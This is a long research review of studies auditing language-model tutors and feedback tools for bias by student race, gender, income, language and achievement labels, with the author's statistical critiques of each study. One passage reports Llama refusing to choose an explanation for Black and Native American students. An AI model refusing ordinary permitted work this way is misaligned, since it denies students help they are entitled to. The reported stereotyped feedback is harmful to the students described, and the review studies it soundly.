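The evidence that student attributes compound each other's effects is thinner than the evidence for their separate effects. Adding attributes to the profiles one by one raised the variance of the grade levels from 3.77 to 5.31, but each new attribute that affects the language adds variance even if the effects simply add up. There was also a gap of 1.15 grade levels between high-income students at elite institutes and low-income students at state colleges. Simple addition could also produce a gap larger than either attribute produces alone.

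A better test is whether one disadvantage lowers the level more when a student has another. Disability lowered the level by 1.06 grades for students from Scheduled Tribes, 0.74 for those from general castes, 0.68 for those from Other Backward Classes and 0.54 for those from Scheduled Castes. The largest and smallest reductions were both for disadvantaged groups, so disadvantages can interact, but not as consistently as "compounding" suggests.

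Indian students who had gone to school in Hindi or a regional language got simpler explanations than those schooled in English, with a d of 0.14 to 0.26 in three of the models. The paper also reports a gap of more than 2.6 grade levels between the two groups at the elite institutes, which is hard to reconcile with effects that small. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that simpler English could help some of these students, but the model had no sample of their English and relied only on the label.

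### Readability is not teaching quality

Both studies measure the complexity of an explanation by averaging three readability formulas, which count things like sentence length and syllables. One of them, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, is

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

If every sentence in an explanation has 20 words, splitting each one in two without changing a word lowers the grade from this formula by 3.9 levels and the average of all three formulas by about 3.1. The drop in the average is larger than the widest gap between privileged and marginalised profiles, even though the mathematics is unchanged.

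An example from Gupta and colleagues shows both the problem with the measure and why the gaps may still matter. Qwen explained the same electric circuit question to two students. Its explanation for a wealthy student from an elite institute assumed "a solid understanding of basic physics concepts" and was written at grade 18.7. Its explanation for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area included a promise to use simple language and everyday examples, and was written at grade 8.4.

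The more complex explanation makes the same physics error as the simpler one. Both calculate the voltage across the capacitor as 200 − 100 = 100 volts. In a circuit with alternating current, the voltages across a lamp and a capacitor peak at different times, so simple subtraction doesn't give the right voltage. The correct figure is $\sqrt{200^2 - 100^2}$, or about 173 volts. The first explanation still reaches the correct final answer because it doesn't use the wrong voltage in the last step.

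The simpler version has the advantage of explaining what a phase angle is before asking the student to find one. But it used so much of its length limit on the basics that it never reached the solution. A beginner might still have preferred it, while a student who already knew the basics would have learned nothing new. The profile doesn't show whether a student already knows the basics, and Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which level is best for learning.

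Readability scores can also miss important differences between comments. A comment that praises a student's story and one that asks for evidence can have the same grade level. So the small effects of race in these two studies don't show that models treat students of different races alike.

### A label added to an essay

Tan and colleagues studied the wording of language models' comments on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. Half the essays were about compulsory community service and half were about a supposed face on Mars. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B commented on each essay in the role of an English teacher. The researchers either added one sentence about the student to the prompt, such as "The student is female", or left the student undescribed.

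To find out which words changed, they compared each word's odds in two sets of comments:

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log\frac{q_w}{1-q_w}$$

Here $p_w$ is word $w$'s share of all words when the prompt includes the label, and $q_w$ is its share in the comparison set. A fairly rare word that becomes twice as common has a $\delta_w$ of about 0.7. The method pulls both shares towards the word's overall share, much as Kelley's formula pulls scores towards a mean, so that rare words don't produce extreme results. The researchers kept words with a statistically significant change in more than one model, removed words about the essay topics, and listed the top 20 for each label. The table gives a selection.

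| Label | Compared with | More common in the feedback | Less common in the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | powerful, experience, systemic, excellent | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | White | English, verb, family, cultural | evidence, reasoning, counterargument |
| Asian | White | respect, culture, academic, polished | evidence, vague, confusing |
| Female | Male | love, empathy, feel, wonderful | specific, why, data, contradict |
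| English language learner | No label | spelling, tense, apostrophe, mistake | argument, evidence, detail |
| Learning disability | No label | easier, shorter, simpler, let's | reasoning, analysis, compelling |
| Low achievement | High achievement | error, spelling, should, proofread | nuanced, depth, consider, potential |
| Unmotivated | Motivated | love, great, let's, interesting | structure, clarity, grammatical |

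Some of the comments are crude. GPT-4o told a student labelled Asian to capitalise "I" as a sign of self-respect, and suggested "family responsibilities" to a Hispanic student as a reason against community service. GPT-3.5 Turbo used the phrase "girls like us" when writing to a girl.

The feedback worsened in different ways for different groups. The label "Hispanic" shifted comments from argument to English, while students labelled Black got fewer comments on either and more praise instead. Tan and colleagues write that the feedback assumed limited English for Black students too, but in their own word lists "spelling", "correct" and "grammar" were all less common for Black students than for White ones, so the problem for Black students looks more like missing criticism.

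To measure the shift, the researchers calculated what share of the words in the feedback came from each label's list of 20 words, ignoring common words and words about the topic. With the English learner label, the share from that label's list rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. With the label "Black", the share from its list rose from 1.0% to 2.9%, and with "female" it rose only from 6.1% to 6.7%. These figures probably exaggerate the shifts somewhat, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they counted them. Choosing the words from feedback on half of the essays and counting them in feedback on the other half would avoid this.

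The lists of top words from the two essay topics shared 63–72% of their words for achievement, motivation and learning needs, but only 24–38% for race and gender. Although many of the words that differed were near-synonyms, the details of the stereotype evidently depend on the essay topic.

Names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily had weaker and less consistent effects than the labels. However, names associated with Black students did increase the model's use of words linked to the label "Black". Deleting the label would therefore remove most, but perhaps not all, of the effect this experiment measured.

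### Guessing without evidence and ignoring evidence

A model told only that a student is poor has to guess from that label how to adapt. A human tutor might guess too, or might ask the student a question first. Weissburg and colleagues' choosing task ruled out questions because its instructions allowed the model to answer only with the letter of its choice.

Weissburg and colleagues say that their experiments resemble a first meeting, after which a tutor might correct itself as it learned more. Such correction would make the bias less serious, but testing for it requires experiments with whole conversations, and theirs used single prompts.

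The essay experiment is stronger evidence of stereotyping because the prompt included the student's work. The model could have based the number of corrections on the essay itself rather than on a group average, but the label still changed the feedback.

Tan and colleagues found that the labels often affected the feedback about ten times as much as the essay's quality score or the real student's background did. This comparison favours the labels because the researchers had picked the words for their sensitivity to labels, so it does not show that the models mostly ignored the essays.

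The label "does not meet academic standards" is a different case because it summarises earlier work, but it is a poor substitute for the student's record, as it doesn't show what the student found hard. Most of the contrast in the table came from the label "exceeds academic standards", which lowered the share of words on the low-achievement list by 4.3 percentage points compared with no label. "Does not meet academic standards" raised that share by 2.4 points. The students most disadvantaged by these labels may therefore be those not described as excellent.

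The prompts may have invited the result. They told the model to address the student's needs, then stated that the student was Hispanic. People don't usually mention irrelevant facts in instructions, so a cooperative reader would assume that ethnicity was supposed to matter. Even the label "White" raised the share of words on the list for Black students by about a third, from 1.0% to 1.4%, which gives this explanation some support. Researchers could test it further by adding a fact that clearly doesn't matter, such as that the student is left-handed, or by placing the label among many other details in a long profile.

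I don't think the objection makes the result harmless, because a school platform that sends a student's profile to a tutor gives the same hint, even if nobody intends it.

### When praise or simpler wording might help

An unmotivated student may need encouragement before a list of corrections, and shorter sentences can help a student who struggles to read. But in the essay experiment, praise often replaced criticism. The head of the National Writing Project, an American nonprofit, told The Hechinger Report that she feared Black and Hispanic students might not be "pushed to learn" to write better.

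*Low expectations don't always sound like low expectations* (Pedro, 2026), a post on an education research blog, describes a review by Eddie Brummelman and colleagues, who argue that praise, help and consolation can all unintentionally signal to a child that the teacher expects little. The review proposes a theory and doesn't test it with a new experiment.

Research on "wise feedback" suggests how to encourage students without dropping the criticism. Diversifying Econ's *Wise feedback* quotes a study in which Black students who received plain criticism were less motivated than White students and rated the person who gave it as more biased. When the criticism came with a statement of high standards and an assurance that the student could meet them, Black students responded as positively as White students. This worked better than softening the criticism with praise.

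The same words can affect two groups differently, which is the best argument for letting a tutor consider race. But in this study, students in both groups identified more with the relevant skills and careers after wise feedback, so a tutor could give it to every student without considering race.

The choice of verbs may also matter. Scientific American's *Useful Feedback, More Than Praise, Helps Students Flourish* argues for feedback that leaves students some control over their work, and suggests that it may be especially powerful for children from marginalised backgrounds. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, feedback to students labelled as English learners or low achievers used "consider" less often and "should" more often. If the argument is right, these labels reduced that kind of feedback for some of the students who could benefit most from it.

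None of the three audits measured learning, so they can't settle whether any particular change helped or hurt.

### Are human teachers any better?

People also hold back criticism from minority students, and one study that Tan and colleagues review suggests that they fear appearing racist. Training that discourages offensive replies could have a similar effect on a language model. Llama's refusals to pick an explanation for Black and Native American students look like a result of such training, though nobody has traced them to it.

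Teachers also react to achievement labels. *High expectations are also about the tasks we give students* (Pedro, 2026) describes an experiment in which Marilyn DePietto and Bruce Torff showed 157 maths teachers the same eight tasks. Half of the questionnaires were about high-achieving students and half were about low-achieving ones. The results suggest that teachers offer different levels of challenge depending on the label.

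The largest recent experiment is by Yasemin Copur-Gencturk, Ian Thacker and Joseph Cimpian, who had 963 American teachers write feedback on students' maths work. The work was always the same, but the photographs beside it showed students of different races and genders. A random half of the teachers also had to emphasise high standards and make clear that the student could meet them. Pedro (2026), in *What happens when teachers are asked to communicate high expectations?*, gives the results:

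| Share of feedback with | Usual feedback | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Both strengths and things to improve | 26.4% | 38.6% |
| Positive comments on maths ability | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Negative comments on maths ability | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Negative comments on effort | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The instruction made feedback more complete, but it also led a few teachers to criticise the student instead of the work. Negative comments about ability became more common for Black and White girls. Negative comments about effort increased significantly for every group except White boys. This is weak evidence that the groups differed, because the increase for White boys could have missed significance and still been almost as large as the others. In a University of Southern California announcement, *New study finds that asking teachers to set high expectations*, Evaristo (2026) also calls the race and gender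 differences small.

A developer could easily put the same instruction, to "communicate high expectations", in an LLM tutor's prompt. The result with teachers is a reason to check what the tutor then writes, because this instruction is not the same as the carefully worded feedback that worked in earlier studies.

These experiments can't show whether models are more biased than teachers. The teachers saw photographs of students who did maths, the models were given explicit labels for students who wrote essays, and the researchers counted different things. A fair comparison would give both the same essays and labels. Even a model with the same average bias as teachers could do more harm. A student has many teachers over the years, and their biases vary, but if a whole district uses one model, every student with the same label faces the same bias in every subject.

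### Newer models

All the models in these three audits came out before 2026. Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race*, notes that the essay study did not include newer models such as ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The audits' figures may therefore be too high or too low for the tutors students use today.

Tan and colleagues doubt that larger or better models alone will solve the problem, and cite research in which models that avoid openly biased statements still make biased associations. Their own results offer some support, as the same themes appeared in GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later GPT-4o. But the progress between those two models is small by current standards. A more capable model could be better at detecting that a label adds nothing to the essay, but it could also be better at tailoring its comments to everything in the prompt, including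 the label.

A company can find out for itself which of these is true of its tutor by repeating the essay experiment. This takes 13 versions of the prompt for each of 600 essays, or 7,800 replies. The company should use the tutor's real instructions, because none of the three studies tested a finished tutoring product.

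## Experiments with names, dialect and whole tutoring conversations

Even if nobody tells a tutor a student's race or income, the student supplies identity cues by logging in under a name, writing in a dialect, and mentioning hobbies, food and family. In Tan and colleagues' essay experiment, names had weaker effects than labels, but a long conversation may contain dozens of cues rather than one.

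### How a model guesses who its user is

A language model calculates each word from its internal state. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, searched that state for guesses about the user. They tested three fairly small models that anyone can download: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

The researchers used templates to write the user's side of 14,000 conversations. In each one, the user began with an introduction that either stated their age, gender, race or social class, or gave no personal information. The user then made six requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mentioned neutral things, such as bread and water, while others mentioned things that people stereotypically link to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

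The researchers read the model's guess with a linear probe. If $h$ is the internal state, the probe gives each group $c$ a score,

$$\text{score}_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

and picks the group with the highest one. They trained the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ on the introductions, where they knew the right answer, and included a "no information" option. In the later layers of every model, the probes classified the introductions perfectly.

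When users had not stated a group, stereotyped topics greatly changed the probe's output. For Gemma, the output was "Asian" in 7.4% of conversations with neutral topics and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%.

Such guesses rarely appeared in the models' answers to direct questions. When a user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. But when a user who had talked about stereotypically Asian things asked for a story about a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. An auditor therefore can't find out what a tutor has inferred about a student just by asking it.

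Stereotypes sometimes overrode the identity a user had stated. When users said they were White or non-binary and then mentioned things linked to another group, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. The same happened with users of any stated race who had stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In these cases, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56–74% of the time and the stated one 24–39% of the time. Llama retained stated identities better, though its probe still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. In Rich's program Grundy, by contrast, what a user said about himself could override a stereotype.

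These figures may overstate what happens in ordinary use. Before each reading, the researchers inserted an unfinished sentence such as "I think the race of this user is", which prompts the model to infer the trait. A model explaining fractions may never infer such traits, or may infer them without using them. The probes may also be less reliable in long conversations than in the introductions they were trained on. Even with neutral topics, the probes for Gemma and Llama drifted towards classifying the user as a child. A maths lesson also usually contains fewer clues about the user than a chat about food and hobbies.

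### Steering the guess

The probe's weights can also be used to change the guess. Neplenbroek and colleagues added a multiple of the weights for the group they wanted to the model's internal state at several layers:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + N w_c$$

This worked well when users had stated their group and then mentioned stereotypes about another. After steering, the stated group was the model's most likely completion of the unfinished sentence in more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. But if $N$ was too large, the model answered with only the group's name.

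An algebra tutor would gain little from representing a student's race more strongly. It would more often need steering towards "no information", for students who have said nothing about their group, but this mostly failed. Answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before. This may be because the method adds to the internal state without removing anything, so the information about miso soup is still there. A company that rents its model from another company usually could not use this method anyway, because it has no access to the internal state.

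### Clues inside the maths

Clues can also appear in the work a tutor has to assess. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper, describes a test in which eight models graded two samples of maths work 30 times each. The samples contained the same calculations, but one mentioned organic quinoa from Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals. The other mentioned rice from the discount chain Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras, the parties many Latin American families hold for a girl's fifteenth birthday. Four of the six answers were right, so the correct grade was 67%.

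Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the richer student's work 10 points higher on average, and GPT-4 Turbo graded it 2 points higher. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. The other five models gave both samples full marks every time, even though a third of the answers were wrong, so their equal grades are not evidence of fairness.

The 10-point gap is large, but it comes from a single pair of samples. Grading that pair 30 times shows that the difference is stable but does not show that it would appear with other students' work. The gap may also have a simpler cause, because the abstract prints one answer as $23.03 in the richer student's work and $23.0 in the poorer student's. If the models were given the same text, there was a legitimate reason to mark the poorer student down.

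### Five tutors and a simulated student

A tutor makes many decisions during a conversation, rather than the single decision involved in grading. It has to notice a mistake, choose how to mention it, and decide how much of the answer to give away. Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) tested in *EduFair-Bench* whether a student's identity affects these decisions.

The experiment used 907 maths questions and up to 500 each in physics and chemistry. Five models acted as tutors: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and TutorRL, a copy of Qwen given extra training in tutoring. GPT-5-mini tutored on only 30% of the questions because of its cost. The student was always another copy of Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to act struggling and unmotivated, make mistakes and often ask for the answer.

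In the main experiment, only the tutor's instructions mentioned the student's identity, so the student could change its behaviour only in response to what the tutor wrote. The instructions used a phrase such as "a Grade 9 female student", which had nine versions: female or male, native-born or immigrant, with English or another language as a first language, and from a low-income, middle-class or high-income family.

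Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then judged each of the tutor's turns on five behaviours:

- whether the tutor responded to the student's specific mistake
- whether it gave away part of the answer
- whether it broke the problem into a smaller step for the student to do
- whether it left the student with a clear next action
- whether it softened its corrections.

The judge's labels agreed well with those of human researchers on a test set of 180 turns, with agreement scores of 0.79 to 1.00.

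For each behaviour, Zhao and colleagues compared the tutor's scores on the same question under two identities. They ranked the differences by size and added up the ranks of those that favoured the first group ($W^+$) and the second ($W^-$). The effect size is

$$r = \frac{W^+ - W^-}{W^+ + W^-}.$$

It is 1 if every difference favours the first group, −1 if every difference favours the second, and 0 if they balance. Zhao and colleagues treat values above 0.10 or below −0.10 as meaningful.

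In maths, identity mostly affected whether the tutor set a smaller step or a clear next action. In physics and chemistry, it mostly affected the tone of corrections and whether the tutor responded to the student's mistake. The paper concludes that language and immigration matter more than gender and income, that more capable tutors are not fairer, and that training a model to tutor moves bias from one behaviour to another without removing it.

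### How much of this is noise

The conclusions rest on averages of $|r|$, the effect size without its sign. Chance pushes these averages above zero, as it does with ABROCA. If identity made no difference and the tutor's scores differed only by chance on $n$ questions, the average $|r|$ would be between $0.80/\sqrt{n}$ and $0.92/\sqrt{n}$. That is about 0.12 for 50 questions, 0.09 for 100 and 0.04 for 400.

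The average $|r|$ across all tutors, subjects and identities was 0.10. Chance alone would produce this if the scores differed on about 65 to 85 questions in each comparison, but the benchmark's tables don't give the actual number, which probably varies a lot. On most of the 907 maths questions, there may have been some difference in how often the tutor set a clear next step. If there was a difference on 600 of them, chance would explain only about 0.04 of Qwen's 0.17 on that behaviour, so part of that effect is probably real.

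The results for tone are more doubtful. Tone is scored only after a student makes a mistake, and a tutor that almost always softens its corrections will score the same under both identities on most questions. The few questions where the scores differ could then produce a large $r$ by chance. The results for GPT-5-mini are also noisier than the rest, because with 150 physics questions instead of 500, chance effects would be about 1.8 times as large.

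The published confidence intervals can't be used to judge the noise. They appear to extend $0.10 + 0.4|r|$ to either side of the estimate, up to a limit of 0.28. A real interval would be narrower for a tutor that had worked through more questions, but for an effect of +0.011 in maths, the interval is the same for Llama with 907 questions as for GPT-5-mini with 272. Under this formula, an interval excludes zero whenever $|r|$ is above 0.167, whatever the sample size, and Zhao and colleagues count every such case as a "fairness violation".

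Ignoring the sign also hides which group the tutor favoured. In physics, the effect of first language on responding to mistakes was +0.40 for TutorRL, −0.32 for GPT-5-mini and −0.63 for DeepSeek. TutorRL therefore favoured the opposite group from the other two tutors, whichever group the plus sign stands for. Across all five tutors and three subjects, the effect on this behaviour was positive eight times and negative seven times. The average with signs is only −0.02, while the average without signs is 0.19, which looks like a serious bias.

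DeepSeek's −0.63 is the largest effect in the benchmark, and it may well be real. If its scores differed on 50 or more questions, chance would be very unlikely to explain the effect, even with 300 effects in the tables. But DeepSeek also strongly influences the ranking of identities, as the averages of $|r|$ with and without it show.

| Identity given to the tutor | All five tutors | Without DeepSeek |
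|---|---|---|
| First language | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| Income | 0.102 | 0.106 |
| Immigration | 0.097 | 0.081 |
| Gender | 0.084 | 0.098 |

Even with all five tutors included, immigration produces a slightly smaller gap than income, and without DeepSeek it produces the smallest gap. The claim that language and immigration produce the largest gaps therefore depends mainly on DeepSeek's results.

The evidence that tutor training shifts bias from one aspect of tutoring to another, rather than reducing it, is also mixed. In physics, TutorRL had a smaller average effect on tone than Qwen, the model it was trained from (0.16, down from 0.29), but a larger one on responding to mistakes (0.21, up from 0.15). Zhao and colleagues report a similar increase for responding to mistakes in maths. But in chemistry, which they leave out of this comparison, that effect fell from 0.24 to 0.13. The overall average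 $|r|$ fell from 0.113 to 0.095. The training may have reduced bias slightly, or the change may be noise.

Stating an identity in the prompt affected Llama less than it affected the other tutors. The paper describes Llama as the smallest model, although Qwen and TutorRL are slightly smaller. The same model also played the student, which may have made Llama's conversations more uniform. Five tutors are too few to establish much about how fairness relates to capability.

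### Names and mismatched identities

In a second experiment, the tutor received one of four names (Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon) instead of a label. The average $|r|$ was about 0.07 in maths and chemistry and 0.14 in physics. Llama, which had reacted little to labels, reached 0.21 in physics when both the gender and the ethnic association of the name changed.

Each combination of gender and ethnicity had only one name, so an effect of "Wei" may be specific to that name rather than apply to Asian boys in general. None of the names were associated with Black or Hispanic students, the groups that most concern about American tutors focuses on. The noise problem applies here too, and it's hard to see why a name would matter twice as much in physics as in chemistry.

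A third experiment tried to separate the tutor's reaction from the student's behaviour. The researchers told the simulated student it was female or male, and told the tutor either the same or the opposite. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gap between female and male students was larger when the two descriptions differed. For Qwen in maths, the average $|r|$ was 0.24 with mismatched descriptions and 0.07 with matching ones.

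Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the tutor's handling of gender is a major source of bias. If the two influences simply add up, the gap is $S + T$ when the descriptions match and $S - T$ when they clash, where $S$ is the effect of telling the student that it is female and $T$ is the effect of telling the tutor so. If $S$ is 0.16 and $T$ is −0.08, the gaps are 0.08 and 0.24, close to Qwen's. But if $S$ is 0.08 and $T$ is −0.16, the gaps are −0.08 and 0.24, which look the same without their signs. So the result suggests that both influences exist and pull in opposite directions, but the signed effects are needed to show which is larger.

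### What a simulated student can stand in for

A simulated student keeps no memory between attempts, so researchers can give it the same question under nine identities. Zhao and colleagues also point out that an audit with real students might expose them to harmful teaching.

The student in EduFair-Bench was the same program with the same instructions each time, but its replies depended on what the tutor wrote. A small difference in the tutor's first turn could therefore lead to a different conversation. If the student then happened to make a harder mistake, that would change the tutor's later scores. This can happen with real students too, but it adds noise to every comparison.

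The simulated student also had no first language, immigrant family or income. When the tutor's instructions described the student as a non-native English speaker, the same model still wrote the student's messages, which showed no sign of trouble with English. This makes the design good at detecting a reaction to the label alone, but it can't show whether the tutor would help a real learner of English who misread a question.

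Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that simulated students differ from real ones in their mistakes, their persistence and how they ask for help. Every student in the benchmark was struggling, so it can't show whether a tutor would hold back a strong student because of a label. The benchmark also doesn't measure learning, since a language model playing a confused student may already be able to answer correctly.

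### Dialect

Dialect is harder to test than a name, because changing it changes the whole message. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) describes a method in which an auditor collects realistic questions from users, rewrites them in several dialects, sends each version to the chatbot many times, and compares the quality of the replies. The auditor can use the chatbot's own website or build a copy from the developer's instructions. The paper uses Khanmigo as a hypothetical running example, but the chatbot it tests is Rufus, Amazon's customer service assistant.

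The rewriting has to keep the mathematics and the amount of information the same, or the chatbot may respond to differences in those instead. In its report *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments*, UPchieve, an American nonprofit that connects students with volunteer tutors, describes trying to use language models to translate tutoring sessions into African American English and Mexican Spanglish. The models mostly produced ordinary Spanish or an outdated caricature of African American English, and UPchieve gave up on the test. It may be easier to start from messages that students wrote in a dialect and change only the dialect features to standard English.

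UPchieve's failed translations suggest that a model unable to write a dialect convincingly may also misread students who use it. Any resulting harm would come from the model's poor grasp of the dialect rather than from stereotyping.

### Tests of products in use

UPchieve tested whether language models could estimate students' maths skills from transcripts of their sessions with human tutors. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus read 66 transcripts and predicted each student's score on a standard maths test, which UPchieve compared with the real score. UPchieve's head of product says in Digital Promise's *How Three Organizations Are Using GenAI to Advance Equity* (2024), "we couldn't find any blatant racism".

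That description is accurate, but the test was very small. The published statistics imply that it compared only 45 or 46 sessions across five groups. With nine sessions in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. On UPchieve's measure of the gap between predicted and real scores, students who were both Black and Hispanic averaged about 15% lower than White students, and the difference for Asian students was larger. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the test could not rule them out.

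UPchieve was more worried by two patterns its staff saw in the models' reasoning. The models tended to accept students' statements that they were bad at maths, whether or not this was true. That could lower the ability estimates for students whose culture encourages modesty, which UPchieve suggests as a possible reason for the gap among Asian students. The models also commented on "professionalism" and "communication", even though UPchieve had told them to judge only maths. In both cases the models treated a student's manner, which can differ between groups, as evidence of skill.

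Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, reported a clearer difference in August 2025, though it tested tools for teachers rather than tutors that talk to students. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), testers asked MagicSchool and Google's Gemini for a plan to help a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the request 50 times with names associated with White students and 50 times with names associated with Black students. The plans for Black students were more punitive overall. Gemini recommended calm, "non-escalating" responses for Annie and "immediate" responses for Lakeesha, and its plan for Kareem did not mention positive reinforcement.

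Each plan looked reasonable on its own. In *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* (Prothero, 2025), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the differences appeared only when testers compared all the plans for one group with all those for the other. A teacher who requests a plan for one child has nothing to compare it with.

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the finding, though Google switched off its shortcut for writing such plans while it investigated. The disagreement is hard to settle from the examples because two plans for the same name would also differ in wording, and anyone who knows which plan is Lakeesha's may see a pattern that isn't there. A stronger test would hide the names from the people comparing the plans and count specific features, such as how many plans include positive reinforcement. MagicSchool also tells teachers not to enter names, which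 would prevent this problem if teachers complied.

A product can also avoid stereotyping by hardly adapting at all. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the school version of Gemini handled obvious stereotypes well, though subtler biases remained. But it gave a sixth-grader and a high school senior the same answers, written at about an eleventh-grade level. The opposite mistake is to adapt once and never check again. Torney warned Prothero that a struggling reader who gets simplified texts for a whole year won't progress to grade-level texts.

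Companies often build a tutor on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that usually comes from another company, and they can replace that model without changing the tutor's name. Vinodh, Harvey and colleagues (2025) therefore audited one tutor with several foundation models in *Evaluating an AI Tutor for Bias Across Different Foundation Models*. Zhao and colleagues cite this study as evidence of demographic bias in commercial tutors.

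Some companies can already repeat such checks. Carnegie Learning, which makes MATHia, has connected its tutor LiveHint AI to a platform for randomised trials, according to Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025). The company can therefore measure how a new model or new instructions affect students' performance. If it also compared groups of students, it could see whether a change helped some groups more than others.

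### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree partly because they differ in size. UPchieve's 46 sessions were too few to detect a moderate bias, while a benchmark with hundreds of questions per comparison can detect effects too small to matter to a student.

The risk of stereotyping also depends on the task. Stereotypes have little room to affect a model's judgement of whether $50 minus $26.97 is $23.03, as long as the model does the subtraction. A plan for an aggressive child has no single right answer, and the request mentions aggression, a subject on which stereotypes about Black children are common. Commenting on an essay is more like writing that plan than checking a sum, so a tutor's good result in maths grading is weak evidence about its essay feedback.

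Some tests may also be less reliable because developers have trained models on them. UPchieve suspects this may have happened with a public set of prompts it used to compare how models wrote about Black and White Americans. The newer models were slightly more positive about Black Americans, while the much older GPT-2 still showed the bias against them that earlier researchers had found. A model trained on the test could pass it and still respond differently to a student because she is called Lakeesha in a task it wasn't trained on.

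Finally, the audits define bias differently. UPchieve and Common Sense Media looked for a disadvantage to particular groups, whereas EduFair-Bench counts a difference in either direction as bias. If one tutor is slightly worse for immigrants and another is slightly better, EduFair-Bench finds bias in both, while the two differences cancel out in an average. A school district normally buys one tutor, so it needs to know the size and direction of the difference for that tutor.

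## Tests of whether language-model tutors respond to demonstrated skill

A tutor that taught everybody the same lesson would get a perfect score on an audit that changes only the student's identity. To find out whether a tutor adapts to skill, researchers have to change the student's record instead and see whether the teaching changes.

### Deleting one piece of evidence at a time

Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, ran such a test with records of ten students using Lynnette, an intelligent tutoring system for linear equations, while a parent helped them. They took 75 situations from the records, each covering 30 seconds of work, and asked a language model to suggest three messages the parent could send next.

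1. For each situation, the researchers wrote a full prompt and five copies, each with one piece of evidence missing. The pieces were the student's correct steps, the student's wrong steps, the hints already shown, Lynnette's suggested next step, and the names of the skills involved.
2. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o each answered all 450 prompts, which gave 1,350 replies.
3. An embedding model turned each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
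4. For each model and each missing piece, the researchers measured the distance $d$ between the reply with the piece ($x_j$) and the reply without it ($y_j$), and averaged it over the situations:

$$D = \frac{1}{75}\sum_{j=1}^{75} d(x_j, y_j)$$

5. They then shuffled the same 150 replies into random pairs and averaged the distances again, 1,000 times. A deletion had a significant effect if $D$ was larger than at least 95% of the shuffled averages.

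Only one of the 15 combinations passed. Llama 3 70B's replies changed significantly when the student's wrong steps were missing (p = 0.035). Borchers and Shou conclude that language-model tutors are unlikely to match the learning benefits of older tutoring systems.

The threshold was very high, though, because nearly all the shuffled pairs joined replies to different situations. To use invented figures, if two replies to the same prompt are 0.1 apart, replies with and without the student's errors are 0.2 apart, and replies to different situations are 0.4 apart, the test would find no effect even though deleting the errors doubled the difference. It would be fairer to send each full prompt twice and use the distance between the two replies as the measure of chance variation.

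Ten of the 15 p-values were above 0.99, which means that the replies with and without the deleted piece were reliably more alike than random pairs. So the models were responding to something in the situation, though it may have been only the equation. The one positive result, a p-value of 0.035, would normally be weak evidence among 15 uncorrected tests, but it is more convincing here because a deletion that had no effect should give a p-value close to 1.

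Some deletions also removed very little. A prompt without the skill name "divide-const" could still contain the suggestion to divide both sides by 2, and a student who had made no mistakes had no wrong steps to delete. A model could therefore use a student's record sensibly and still give nearly the same reply after a deletion.

A change in the embedding also doesn't reliably measure a change in teaching. For the equation 4x − 2 = 6, "add 2 to both sides" is good advice and "subtract 2 from both sides" is bad advice, but the two sentences would probably have similar embeddings. Two ways of saying "well done" could have less similar embeddings than those two sentences.

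Borchers and Shou therefore rated the quality of the replies separately, using a program built to assess human tutors. Llama 3 8B scored highest, with 68% of its replies to errors rated as sound, compared with 55% for GPT-4o and 47% for Llama 3 70B. But its replies had not changed significantly in response to any of the deletions. When a student was stuck on 4x − 2 = 6, it suggested asking the student what they thought they should do next to solve for x. That question would suit almost any student, so a tutor could earn a high rating without adapting.

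### Language models as knowledge tracers

A tutor that misreads a student's record can't adapt to it well. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on knowledge tracing, which means predicting from a student's earlier answers whether the next one will be right. They used Llama 3 8B and about 450,000 answers from the ASSISTments homework system. They also fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of the model on the same records that they used to train a deep knowledge tracing network (DKT).

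DKT had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the original language model and 0.77 for the fine-tuned copy. Fine-tuning took 198 hours on two high-end processors, while DKT trained in 51 seconds on a much cheaper one. The original model also predicted far too many correct answers. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, it identified only 20% of the wrong answers in advance.

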